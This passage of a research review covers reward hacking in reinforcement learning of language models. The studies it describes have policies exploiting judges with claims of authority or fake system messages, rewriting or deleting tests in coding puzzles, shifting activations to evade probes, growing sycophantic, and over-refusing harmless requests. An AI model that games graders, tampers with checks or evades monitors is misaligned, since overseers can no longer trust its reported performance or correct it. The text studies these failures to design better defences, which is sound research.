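rewarded examples of a pattern per step, where $p$ is the policy's rate and $f$ the judge's. In one run, the policy made claims of authority in 2.13% of its responses and the judge accepted 61% of them, which gives 3.3 rewarded examples per step. The judge accepted unproven assertions more readily, 90% of the time, but the policy wrote them in only 0.59% of its responses, which gives 1.4. The policy exploited claims of authority first, from step 60.

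The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps, with seven judges and no KL penalty. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong answers that showed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been right in 6 of these runs, and predictions based on the policy's rate alone in 2. In three control runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing, although it trained against the most vulnerable judge.

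The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. Six later runs are more convincing. Each had its own starting policy with just two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one and either the judge's rate or the policy's rate predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

The judge that graded the policy's ordinary answers more accurately was exploited more often. It was a fine-tuned version of the other judge, with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% against the original's 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted bare punctuation on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%.

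Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit earns a larger advantage. A pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group, so the judge's treatment of honest answers also matters. On hard problems the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses, so a pattern they accept half the time has an above-average acceptance rate. They accepted nearly two thirds of responses on easy problems, where the same pattern does worse than an honest attempt. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread even with up to 9.4 rewarded examples per step. A remedy tested only on easy problems could therefore look effective without having done anything.

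### Blocking one pattern at a time

To imitate a patch, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the hard-problem runs with one pattern blocked. If a detection program recognized that pattern in a response, the response counted as wrong. The judge scored all other responses as before. Each repeat used the same judge, starting policy and random seed as the original run.

In two of the four runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, which anyone auditing only the judge would have chosen to fix. This did not change which flaw the policy exploited first, because the policy had started with a different pattern in the original runs and did so again.

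In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern, and the blocking delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The researchers checked every 10 steps, so these delays were one and two checks long. Responses that follow any of these patterns contain no solution, so switching from one pattern to another does not improve the answers.

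Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, including both runs in which that pattern stayed the same. In those three, exploitation began at steps 50, 60 and 80, within the predicted ranges, although these were wide (29 to 102 steps, for example). The prediction failed in one of the runs where the researchers had blocked the pattern that originally took over. Imitations of a system message had the highest exposure, but the judge accepted only 30% of them, compared with 26% of the policy's responses overall. The pattern therefore had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt and never spread. Claims of authority, which ranked third by exposure, took over instead.

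The delays were short partly because each starting policy had four or five patterns planted at the highest dose, so blocking one usually left another strong one to exploit. Exploitation begins later when exposure is lower, so the benefit of blocking a pattern depends on how much lower the next one's exposure is. In the worked example, the researchers' fitted formula gives an onset of about step 82 for claims of authority. If that pattern had been blocked, the formula would give the next onset as about step 207, for unproven assertions.

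Some judges may have no second flaw that a policy would learn to exploit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and much larger judge, accepted bare punctuation on 85% of problems but no other pattern on more than about 3%. Even if the policy wrote the next most accepted pattern in 4.4% of its responses, it would get only 0.36 rewarded examples per step. The policies in the main runs never exploited a pattern with fewer than 1.92 per step. By this calculation, blocking bare punctuation would have kept a policy from exploiting the other 13 patterns for the whole run. Another recent judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 1.5% of problems, and the researchers didn't train against it. These figures cover only the 14 patterns, and a more capable policy might find other flaws.

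Exposure also suggests which flaw a policy would exploit under judge rotation. Suppose a policy writes patterns A and B equally often. One judge accepts A 90% of the time, four others always reject it, and all five accept B 40% of the time. Trained against the first judge alone, the policy should exploit A first. If the five judges take turns, the average acceptance rate for A falls to 18% while B's stays at 40%. The policy should then exploit B first, after a little over twice as many steps as it would have taken to exploit A. Rotation would have delayed the hacking and moved it to the flaw that all the judges share. Lyu and colleagues trained each policy against a single judge, so this is an extrapolation from their results.

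This is the only experiment on displacement in which the researchers made their predictions in advance and could check every answer against a known result. It had only four blocking runs, all with one small policy.

### Pressure that moves without a remedy

Exposure predicts only the first flaw a policy exploits. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy later exploited a second pattern. Five of those runs had no pattern blocked. In every case, the judge accepted the later pattern more readily than the earlier one.

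In two of these runs, the judge accepted bare punctuation on 69% of problems and empty opening words on 86%. At first it accepted only about 21% of the policy's responses, so both patterns scored well above average. Punctuation spread first because the policy wrote it about four times as often. Once punctuation filled most of each group, the group's average acceptance rate approached 69%, and only a pattern with a higher rate, such as the empty openings, could still spread. The empty openings passed the threshold for exploitation 10 steps after punctuation in one run and 130 steps after it in the other, and had replaced punctuation in both runs by step 300.

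If an experimenter had introduced a remedy against punctuation at step 100 of the slower run, the policy's switch to empty openings by step 300 would have looked exactly like displacement, even though it would have happened without the remedy. Only an untreated run of the same length can show this.

These takeovers also suggest that the two blocks that seemed useless were slightly useful. Blocking the most readily accepted pattern did not change which flaw came first, but it removed the pattern most likely to take over later.

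### A length penalty that left the policy overconfident

The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues is closer to ordinary training and tests one of the six remedies, a length penalty. It compares penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs for each. The prompts were ordinary chat requests, β was 0.02, and responses were limited to 256 tokens during training.

Afterwards they tested the policies on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and 1,000 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On TriviaQA the policies had to state the probability that each answer was right. They also measured how often the policies abandoned a correct answer when asked whether they were sure.

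| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
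| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes seen when it was applied. With the heavier penalty, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points, and confidence became both higher and less informative. The changes under the lighter penalty are in the same direction but are too small to distinguish from chance with four runs.

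Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of the heavier penalty as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. Average confidence was only 0.04 higher under the penalty, while accuracy was 0.15 lower, so the amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. The policy became more overconfident mainly because it got more answers wrong and did not lower its stated confidence to match.

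The penalty also had little bias to correct. Responses grew by only 12 tokens without it, perhaps because of the 256-token limit. The heavier penalty made them 22 tokens shorter than they were before training, so the experiment mostly shows the effects of making a policy terser than it started. A penalty that only cancelled a judge's preference for length might do less damage.

### Whether shorter answers simply carry less information

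Brevity, rather than displacement, could explain the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers leave things out, so a policy that has learned to be brief will do worse on questions it must answer in its own words. The MMLU scores fit this explanation, since a length penalty can't shorten a single-letter multiple-choice answer.

But a trivia answer is usually a name or a date, so there is little to leave out. Missing detail also wouldn't explain why the policy reported higher confidence, or why its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The policy might have lost accuracy by skipping useful reasoning before its answer, but the published results don't show whether it did.

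The heavy penalty may also have damaged some of the policies more generally. The 95% interval for accuracy under this penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error would only account for about ±0.03, so most of that width must come from differences between the four runs. Some runs probably lost far more accuracy than others, which looks more like unstable training than a steady shift from one bias to another, although the stable MMLU scores are evidence against a general collapse.

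If pressure did move to confidence, one plausible route is that reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues found that their five reward models' accuracy in choosing the correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. The other, more direct route is that hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty rewards the policy for dropping them even if the judge's scores don't depend on confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing the first route by checking whether the reward model gives more confident responses to the same prompt higher scores when length is held constant, but they haven't run this test. A useful control for the sceptic's explanation would be to prompt the unpenalized policy for equally short answers and see whether its accuracy also falls.

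The pressure may also have moved to flaws other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit of the same reward model, which tested 17 features and found 10 that the reward model rewarded but a strong language model disfavoured. These 10 included invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. A policy that drifted towards invented details would probably do worse on factual questions, but the experiment did not measure this.

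Sycophancy, as measured by the pushback test, did not change significantly. The link described earlier between shorter responses and endorsing the user suggested that it might rise. However, the starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when challenged, which left less room for an increase, and giving in to pushback is different from endorsing a user's behaviour.

Miao and colleagues, in a different experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, re-tested a length penalty with PPO on three larger models and another reward model. The policy still exploited the reward model by being too cautious and refusing harmless requests. They showed this through examples and did not compare how often it happened with and without the penalty. Refusing too much is nearly the opposite of overconfidence, so if both results hold up, a tester can't assume that a length penalty will push every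 policy towards the same fault.

### Two length corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections that change the scores of an existing reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues proposed the first in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024). It fits a smooth curve of score against length to a large batch of scored responses, then subtracts from each response's score the curve's value at that length. Suppose responses of 500 characters score 2.0 on average and responses of 1,500 characters score 3.0. If a long response scores 3.4 and a short one scores 2.6, the long one leads by 0.8. The curve predicts a lead of 1.0, so the short response wins by 0.2 after the correction.

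This calibration needs no training and takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses. It assumes that true quality is unrelated to length across the batch. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues reported higher average accuracy on RewardBench across 33 reward models, and better policies after DPO with all four combinations of policy and reward model they tried.

The second correction is the linear probe by Fein and colleagues. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers average $h$ over long responses and over short ones, and take the difference between the averages as the direction $p$ that represents length, scaled to length 1. They then remove the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

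$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The reward model computes its score from $h'$ as usual. The probe for open-ended prompts was built from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt.

The re-tests used best-of-N selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the highest-scoring response, with and without the correction. The first table covers 512 general prompts from AlpacaEval. Its correlations are between the score and length of responses to the same prompt. Its length-adjusted win rates compare the response selected with the correction to the one selected without it, so 50% means no difference.

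| Reward model | Correlation: original | Calibration | Probe | Win rate: calibration | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

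The second table covers 807 grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K, with the percentage of picked responses that were correct.

| Reward model | Correlation: original | Calibration | Probe | Accuracy: original | Calibration | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
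| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Across all the AlpacaEval responses, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. As explained earlier, the correlation within a prompt is the one that matters for selection and training. The probe did better by this measure, probably because the researchers built it from long and short responses to the same prompt.

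On the mathematics questions, the calibration made four reward models prefer longer solutions, which they had barely done before. This is probably because harder questions get longer solutions and lower scores, so the calibration adds a bonus for length.

### Sorting the failures

Calibration seems to have overcorrected Skywork Qwen 8B on the general prompts. Its mild preference for longer responses became a stronger preference for shorter ones, and the win rate fell below 50%. But a reversal doesn't always do harm. Skywork Qwen 0.6B had the largest reversal, and its picks improved slightly.

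The calibration lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy in mathematics by 3.6 percentage points, or 29 of the 807 questions. The reward model became worse at picking correct answers, so this is a loss of capability that the grader's taste can't explain. The new preference for longer solutions may have caused it, although the Skywork Llama model acquired almost as strong a preference and lost no accuracy.

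The probe's effect on the AllenAI model is harder to explain. It brought the correlation with length close to zero on both sets of prompts and barely changed accuracy in mathematics, yet the win rate on general prompts fell to 46.2%. Neither a reversed length bias nor a general loss of capability can therefore explain the drop. The probe may have removed something useful for open-ended answers that lay along the same direction, or the reward model may have started to favour some other feature, such as flattery or formatting. The win rate could also be misleading, because its adjustment for length is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case where asking one model for longer or shorter answers moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

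In several cases, the corrections barely changed the results. The calibration left the Skywork Llama model's results unchanged on both sets of prompts, although the model's correlations with length shifted. The probe changed the mathematics results of the four newer reward models by at most 0.2 points, or one or two questions. Its average gain of 0.7 points in mathematics comes entirely from DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models and the most biased towards length. DeBERTa with the probe is the clearest success in the re-tests, which suggests that the correction helps most when the bias is substantial.

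None of these results demonstrates displacement. Lamparth and colleagues measured only the length and quality of the picked responses, so they can't say whether confidence, flattery or any other feature changed. They acknowledge this and describe the failures as either overcorrection or harmful substitution.

Trying a weaker correction would show whether the full one was too strong. The re-tests used each length correction at only one strength, but Fein and colleagues varied the strength of a probe for a different bias. They added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred label tracked whether the answer was correct. For the AllenAI model, this correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength and fell to 0.10 at full strength. For Skywork Qwen 8B, full strength worked best, raising the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. At one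 and a half times full strength, the correlation was below 0.06 in all five reward models.

Their probe for agreement with the user shows that a correction can weaken a useful ability along with a bias. On questions from BigBench, a broad collection of reasoning tasks, the correction reduced how often the reward model Skywork Qwen 8B accepted a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion, from 57.0% to 16.8%, a loss we would miss if we measured only sycophancy.

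Best-of-N tests can also miss changes in the size of the rewards. In one of the Skywork reward models, the probe for expressions of doubt shrank the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. If every score difference shrank by that factor, best-of-N would pick the same responses, but in training with a fixed β, the KL penalty would be nearly four times as strong relative to the reward.

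## Running a fair comparison, and how far planted results carry over

No published trial appears to have tested several of the six remedies against a bias planted in a judge. The closest comparison tests three of them on naturally occurring flaws. The best-controlled experiments use deliberate loopholes in coding and question-answering tasks, but they test other remedies. Together, these studies provide most of what is needed to design the missing trial.

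### Three remedies side by side

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with three baselines: a KL penalty, ODIN's length head and an average of several reward models. The method trains an "auditor" to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations, then cuts the reward of suspicious responses. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on three problems: giving up correct answers when a user disagrees, writing too much, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. Results for two other models were similar.

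| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Tokens | Gaming of tests | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Length head | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Averaged reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
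| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

All three remedies reduced every exploit, but we can't rank them on sycophancy. The KL penalty left more sycophancy than the other two but also kept more of the gain in helpfulness (74%, against about 65%). A stronger KL penalty might have matched the length head on both measures. The table has only one result per remedy, so it doesn't show how sycophancy and helpfulness change together as each remedy is made stronger or weaker.

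The length head also cut sycophancy by 19 points, although it targets only length and should leave other bonuses in place. Agreeable answers may also have tended to be long. Or the policy may have moved less far from its starting point, in which case stopping PPO early would have had the same effect. Early stopping could plausibly have worked here, because Beigi and colleagues found that reward and true performance rose together for a long stretch of the sycophancy run before they diverged.

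In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a bias in the policy rather than the judge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1, which ranked the answers, preferred the version without the word in 79.4% of otherwise similar pairs. A reward model trained on the rankings still scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs, and PPO then raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to 100%. They also tried three more robust kinds of reward model, including one that averages the weights of several models, but none solved the problem without lowering the quality of the responses.

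### Trials with planted loopholes

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test that checks it. A model can solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that anything passes. Passing the test earns the proxy reward, and a hidden check of the arithmetic gives the true reward exactly, without a judge.

The comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated, which was enough for reinforcement learning to raise the policy's cheating rate to 96%. The interventions were two prompts forbidding changes to the tests, penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for detected cheating, a prompt that invited cheating during training and was removed afterwards, and the removal of all cheating examples before fine-tuning.

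All of these mitigations brought cheating below 20%. But the stricter of the two prompts forbidding cheating drove the true reward to zero, so anyone who measured only cheating would have counted a policy that solved nothing as a success. The milder prompt left the true reward near 0.4. With the penalties, the true reward recovered and kept improving. Removing the cheating examples gave the highest true reward, about 0.78.

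The larger penalties worked better, probably because they lower the success rate at which honest attempts earn more than cheating. A penalty of $p$ leaves a cheating response with a reward of $1-p$, while an honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Honest attempts earn more on average only if the policy solves more than a share $1-p$ of the puzzles, which is 75% under the smallest penalty and 25% under the largest. How well a penalty works therefore depends on how good the policy already is at the task.

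Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used better controls in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments and ran every arm with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, the policy can overwrite the function that tests its code. In the medical environment, the reward is 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, which amounts to a planted bias towards sycophancy. In the third, the policy writes biographies and can gain reward by adding false claims.

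The experiments compared each intervention with the model before training, a model trained with the loophole closed, and a model trained with the loophole open and no intervention. The interventions penalized responses that a monitor flagged as hacking. In the coding environment, simple penalties based on a language-model judge or a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the policy's activations) left most runs hacking. Artificial monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time, with errors placed at random, did as well or better, because the policy could learn what the real judge tended to miss but couldn't learn a pattern from random errors. In training with the judge penalty, the share of hacking responses with explanations after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with printed test cases rose from 5% to 21%.

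This is a reason not to use random noise as a stand-in for bias when testing the six remedies. It also shows that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how reliable it will be during training, much as benchmark scores are for reward models.

### A flaw left untreated on purpose

In *Countdown-Code*, the penalties covered every form of cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same puzzle with Qwen3-8B, but its monitor could detect only one form, replacing the test with one that always passes. Under the penalty, this form disappeared, so the monitor detected no cheating. But the policy had learned to delete the check that each number is used once, and did so in about 26% of its responses, up from 1.6% before training.

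They also planted a bonus for certain words. A very small model earned a reward of 1 for answering simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. On questions about colour, it earned another 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite", and the monitor detected all of these except "indeed". The model often used both "indeed" and "actually" when there was no penalty, but settled on "indeed" when there was a penalty.

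This is the nearest precedent for using one planted flaw to detect displacement from another. But the puzzle evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the three runs without any intervention collapsed, leaving little to compare with the 26%.

### The arms of a six-way trial

A trial of the six remedies could use five judges from different developers, with a bonus for length planted in one judge and a bonus for the word "empower" planted in all five. Length penalties and length heads target only length, and averaging and rotation work only against a flaw that some judges lack, so none of these four remedies treats the word bias. Experimenters would therefore look for displacement in the word bias when testing them. The KL penalty and the reward cap act on both biases, so for those two the experimenters would look for displacement in features that nobody planted.

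Half the runs should reverse the arrangement, with the word bias in one judge and the length bias in all five. Otherwise, an apparent difference between shared and individual biases might be a difference between length and word biases. Remedies that need only one judge would use the judge with both biases.

The trial needs three control arms. One trains on the clean reward, and another trains on the judge with both biases and no remedy. The third keeps only the untreated bias, to show how perfectly removing the other bias would affect the untreated one. Running each remedy on the clean reward would also help, because an ensemble might train a better policy than a single judge even without a planted bias.

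To test length heads, experimenters have to put the bias into the preference data. They could sample pairs of responses, score them with the clean judge plus the bonuses, and draw a preference for each pair based on the difference in scores. They would then train an ordinary reward model and a two-headed one on the same preferences. This design adds a known flaw to the labels in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold-judge design and keeps the clean reward available for measurement.

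Before any of this, the experimenters should check that the policy exploits both biases when no remedy is applied. In CHERRL, the policy exploited only six of the eight biases. If the policy hardly ever produces a feature, fine-tuning can raise the starting rate to a known level. In *Countdown-Code*, all three small models tested began hacking earlier when the share of cheating examples was raised from 5% to 10% or 20%, with the total number of examples fixed. The two planted features should also start with similar exposure, Lyu and colleagues' term for how often the policy earns reward from each. Otherwise, the policy may exploit one first for reasons unrelated to the remedy. Some prompts should be hard, because Wong and colleagues found less hacking, with or without monitors, when they trained on easier problems.

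### Tuning and seeds

Each remedy needs to be tested at its own range of strengths, from too weak to matter to so strong that the policy stops learning. The strength of a KL penalty is set by β, and the strength of rotation by how often the judge changes. Using a setting from another experiment isn't enough. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a bonus for answers under 200 tokens. In one example, the policy replaced a correct 205-token solution with a wrong 8-token answer. A smaller weight on the bonus delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

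Final results should come from seeds that were not used for tuning. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on hacking responses from three untreated runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a monitor, the policy showed no sign of shifting its activations to evade it. On seven new seeds, the policy clearly shifted its activations, though the probe still kept hacking down. The seed mostly changes only the order of the training data, so a mitigation can be fitted even to that order.

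Three seeds per arm are too few. If a remedy leaves half of all runs hacking, none of three runs will show hacking about one time in eight, while none of ten will about one time in a thousand. If no run shows hacking, the 95% upper bound on the true hacking rate is 63% with three runs and 26% with ten.

Testing six remedies at four strengths, with two seeds each, takes 48 runs. Running each remedy at its chosen setting, plus the three controls, with ten new seeds each takes another 90. If the 2,000 GPU-hours that Wang and colleagues reported cover about fourteen training runs, the whole trial would need around 20,000 GPU-hours for one starting model and one arrangement of the biases. A well-funded laboratory could easily afford this. An academic group would probably have to test fewer remedies, which seems better than testing all six with too few seeds.

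### Why equal training steps mislead

Suppose a mitigation halves the speed of learning and does nothing else. Without it, the shortcut appears in 7% of responses at step 150 and 70% at step 300, while the clean reward rises from 0.48 to 0.49. With it, the policy at step 300 is where the other policy was at step 150. The mitigation therefore looks excellent in a comparison at step 300, because the shortcut appears in 7% of responses instead of 70% and the clean reward is only 0.01 lower. By step 600, the policy trained with the mitigation also uses the shortcut in 70% of its responses.

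Several real remedies slow learning. A KL penalty does so by design, and rotating among five judges, only one of them biased, may make a shortcut take about five times as long to learn. Experimenters should therefore compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model or improved by the same amount.

Both measures have drawbacks. The clean reward often rises and then falls, so a run can pass through the same value twice, once before it starts hacking and once after. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so a drift of 0.02 nats per token comes to 6 nats for a 300-token answer and 12 for a 600-token one. A remedy that shortens answers will therefore seem to keep the policy closer to its starting point, even if the drift per token is unchanged. It is safest to save checkpoints throughout and plot shortcut prevalence against each measure. A remedy is useful only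 if its curve lies below the untreated run's.

The fair comparison for an ensemble of five small judges may be one larger judge run on the same budget, since a stronger judge alone greatly reduced the hacking in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

### What to report

Lamparth and colleagues turn their theorems about test scores into four recommendations for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

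- Optimize a policy against the corrected reward, by best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measure the change in true reward and in other features on that policy's own responses.
- Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, even if the correction has nothing to do with them.
- Report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, and check that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the outcome.

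With a planted bias, experimenters can also report the clean reward, the prevalence of each planted shortcut, and the onset, which is the step at which the shortcut first appears in more than a fixed share of responses. The number of runs that hacked is worth reporting next to the averages, because if five runs hack completely and five not at all, the 50% average doesn't describe any of them.

The experimenters can measure confidence and sycophancy with the tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran on their length-penalized policies. Both tests take little compute compared with the training.

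### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this table are invented. They show what a report on one remedy, averaging the scores of five judges, might look like when one judge has the length bias and all five reward the word "empower". Each figure represents an average over ten seeds at a distance of 10 nats from the starting model.

| Measure (invented values) | Clean reward only | Both biases, no remedy | Word bias only | Both biases, mean of five judges |
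|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reward | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Average length in tokens | 310 | 590 | 315 | 350 |
| Responses with "empower" | 1% | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Onset of "empower" (step) | none | 190 | 170 | 150 |
| Stated confidence minus accuracy | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Correct answers given up when challenged | 52% | 55% | 53% | 54% |
| Standard deviation of rewards at the start | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

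Averaging removed most of the planted length bias, reducing the excess response length relative to the clean control from 280 tokens to 40. The clean reward also recovered from 0.46 to 0.52. These two results alone would suggest a clear success.

Meanwhile, the share of responses containing "empower" rose from 40% to 60%. The third column shows that removing the length bias perfectly would have produced 6 of those 20 points, so only the other 14 are attributable to the ensemble. If the share has a standard deviation of 9 points across seeds, the margin of error on that 14-point difference is about 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

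The last row suggests a cause. Averaging smoothed out the judges' disagreements, which reduced the spread of the rewards, but the bonus for "empower" stayed the same size because all five judges gave it. With GRPO's normalization, a bonus of 0.3 has more effect when the standard deviation is 0.13 than when it is 0.18. Under Lamparth and colleagues' classification, this is a contaminated success because quality rose but so did another flaw. The experimenters would not have noticed that flaw if they had planted only the length bias.

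### An exploit that nobody planted

*When the Judge Gets Played*, by Jinyan Su, documents a natural exploit in enough detail to compare it with the planted ones. Su trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, for sixteen runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require combining facts, while GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, GPT-4o went from marking about 5% of the model's answers correct to marking about 95% correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions.

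The policy had not learned any facts. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. The judge was also consistent, giving at least 95% of the answers the same mark each time in five repeated gradings.

The policy had learned a style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had section headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Its responses were also longer and used bold text and bullet points.

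To test whether the style was responsible, Su had GPT-4o reformat several models' answers without changing their content, then graded them again. Scores for the other models rose by 7 to 13 points. The hacking model lost 4 points on HotpotQA, as one would expect if its style already suited the judge, but gained 10 on SimpleQA. When a newer model did the reformatting, the hacking model lost a little on both. The test is not conclusive, because the reformatting model could have corrected some wrong answers, and Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference. The overall evidence is still convincing, since the other explanations don't account for the judge accepting several times as many answers as were correct.

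Unlike the planted exploits, this one combined several habits, one of which, inventing context, changed the content of responses as well as their form. It raised the reward by getting wrong answers judged correct, whereas CHERRL's bonus is the same for good and bad answers. It appeared in only one of sixteen runs, while planted biases of a suitable kind are exploited nearly every time. A length penalty might have shortened the responses without removing the headers. Averaging scores across judges would have helped only if the other judges had rewarded the formatting less.

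This experiment does match Wang and colleagues' in some ways. Both used the same small model as the policy, and their planted format bias also took hold late, at about step 300.

### Which results should carry over

Results that don't depend on the form of the bias are the most likely to carry over. For example, averaging can't cancel a flaw that every judge has, whether or not anyone planted it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined verdict of several models improved at mathematics for a while, but then its accuracy fell while the combined reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator. The finding that a correction aimed at length leaves other rewarded features alone doesn't depend on the form of the bias either, nor does the effect of group normalization on small bonuses.

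A mitigation that fails against a planted bias may still work against a natural one, because planted bonuses are often exaggerated. By the exponential formula, a bonus of 0.5 raises a shortcut from 1% to 60% of responses when β is 0.1, but a bonus of 0.05 raises it only to 1.6%. A KL penalty that fails in CHERRL's main setting might be adequate against a mild natural bias. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such a case, in which a policy fooled a small judge with extra brackets and HTML tags, and a KL penalty prevented most of the hacking. Experimenters should plant each bias in at least two sizes, one of them close to what audits of real judges find.

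Successes are less certain to carry over when the mitigation relies on knowing the bias. In a planted test, the experimenter can set a length penalty to exactly match the planted bonus, but nobody knows the size of a natural bias that precisely. A natural bias can also be tied to quality, which a planted bonus that is independent of quality can't reproduce. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, the word "AI" spread even when they selected responses with independent reward models that had no preference for it, because the policy's better answers happened to contain it. The word stopped spreading when the researchers made the answers with and without it equally good.

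Onset times and the ranking of the remedies may not carry over either, because models differ. Khalifa and colleagues found that after the same fine-tuning on slightly contaminated data, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in nearly every response, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did. Leading systems are far larger than either model and can probably find exploits that a 4-billion-parameter policy never would.

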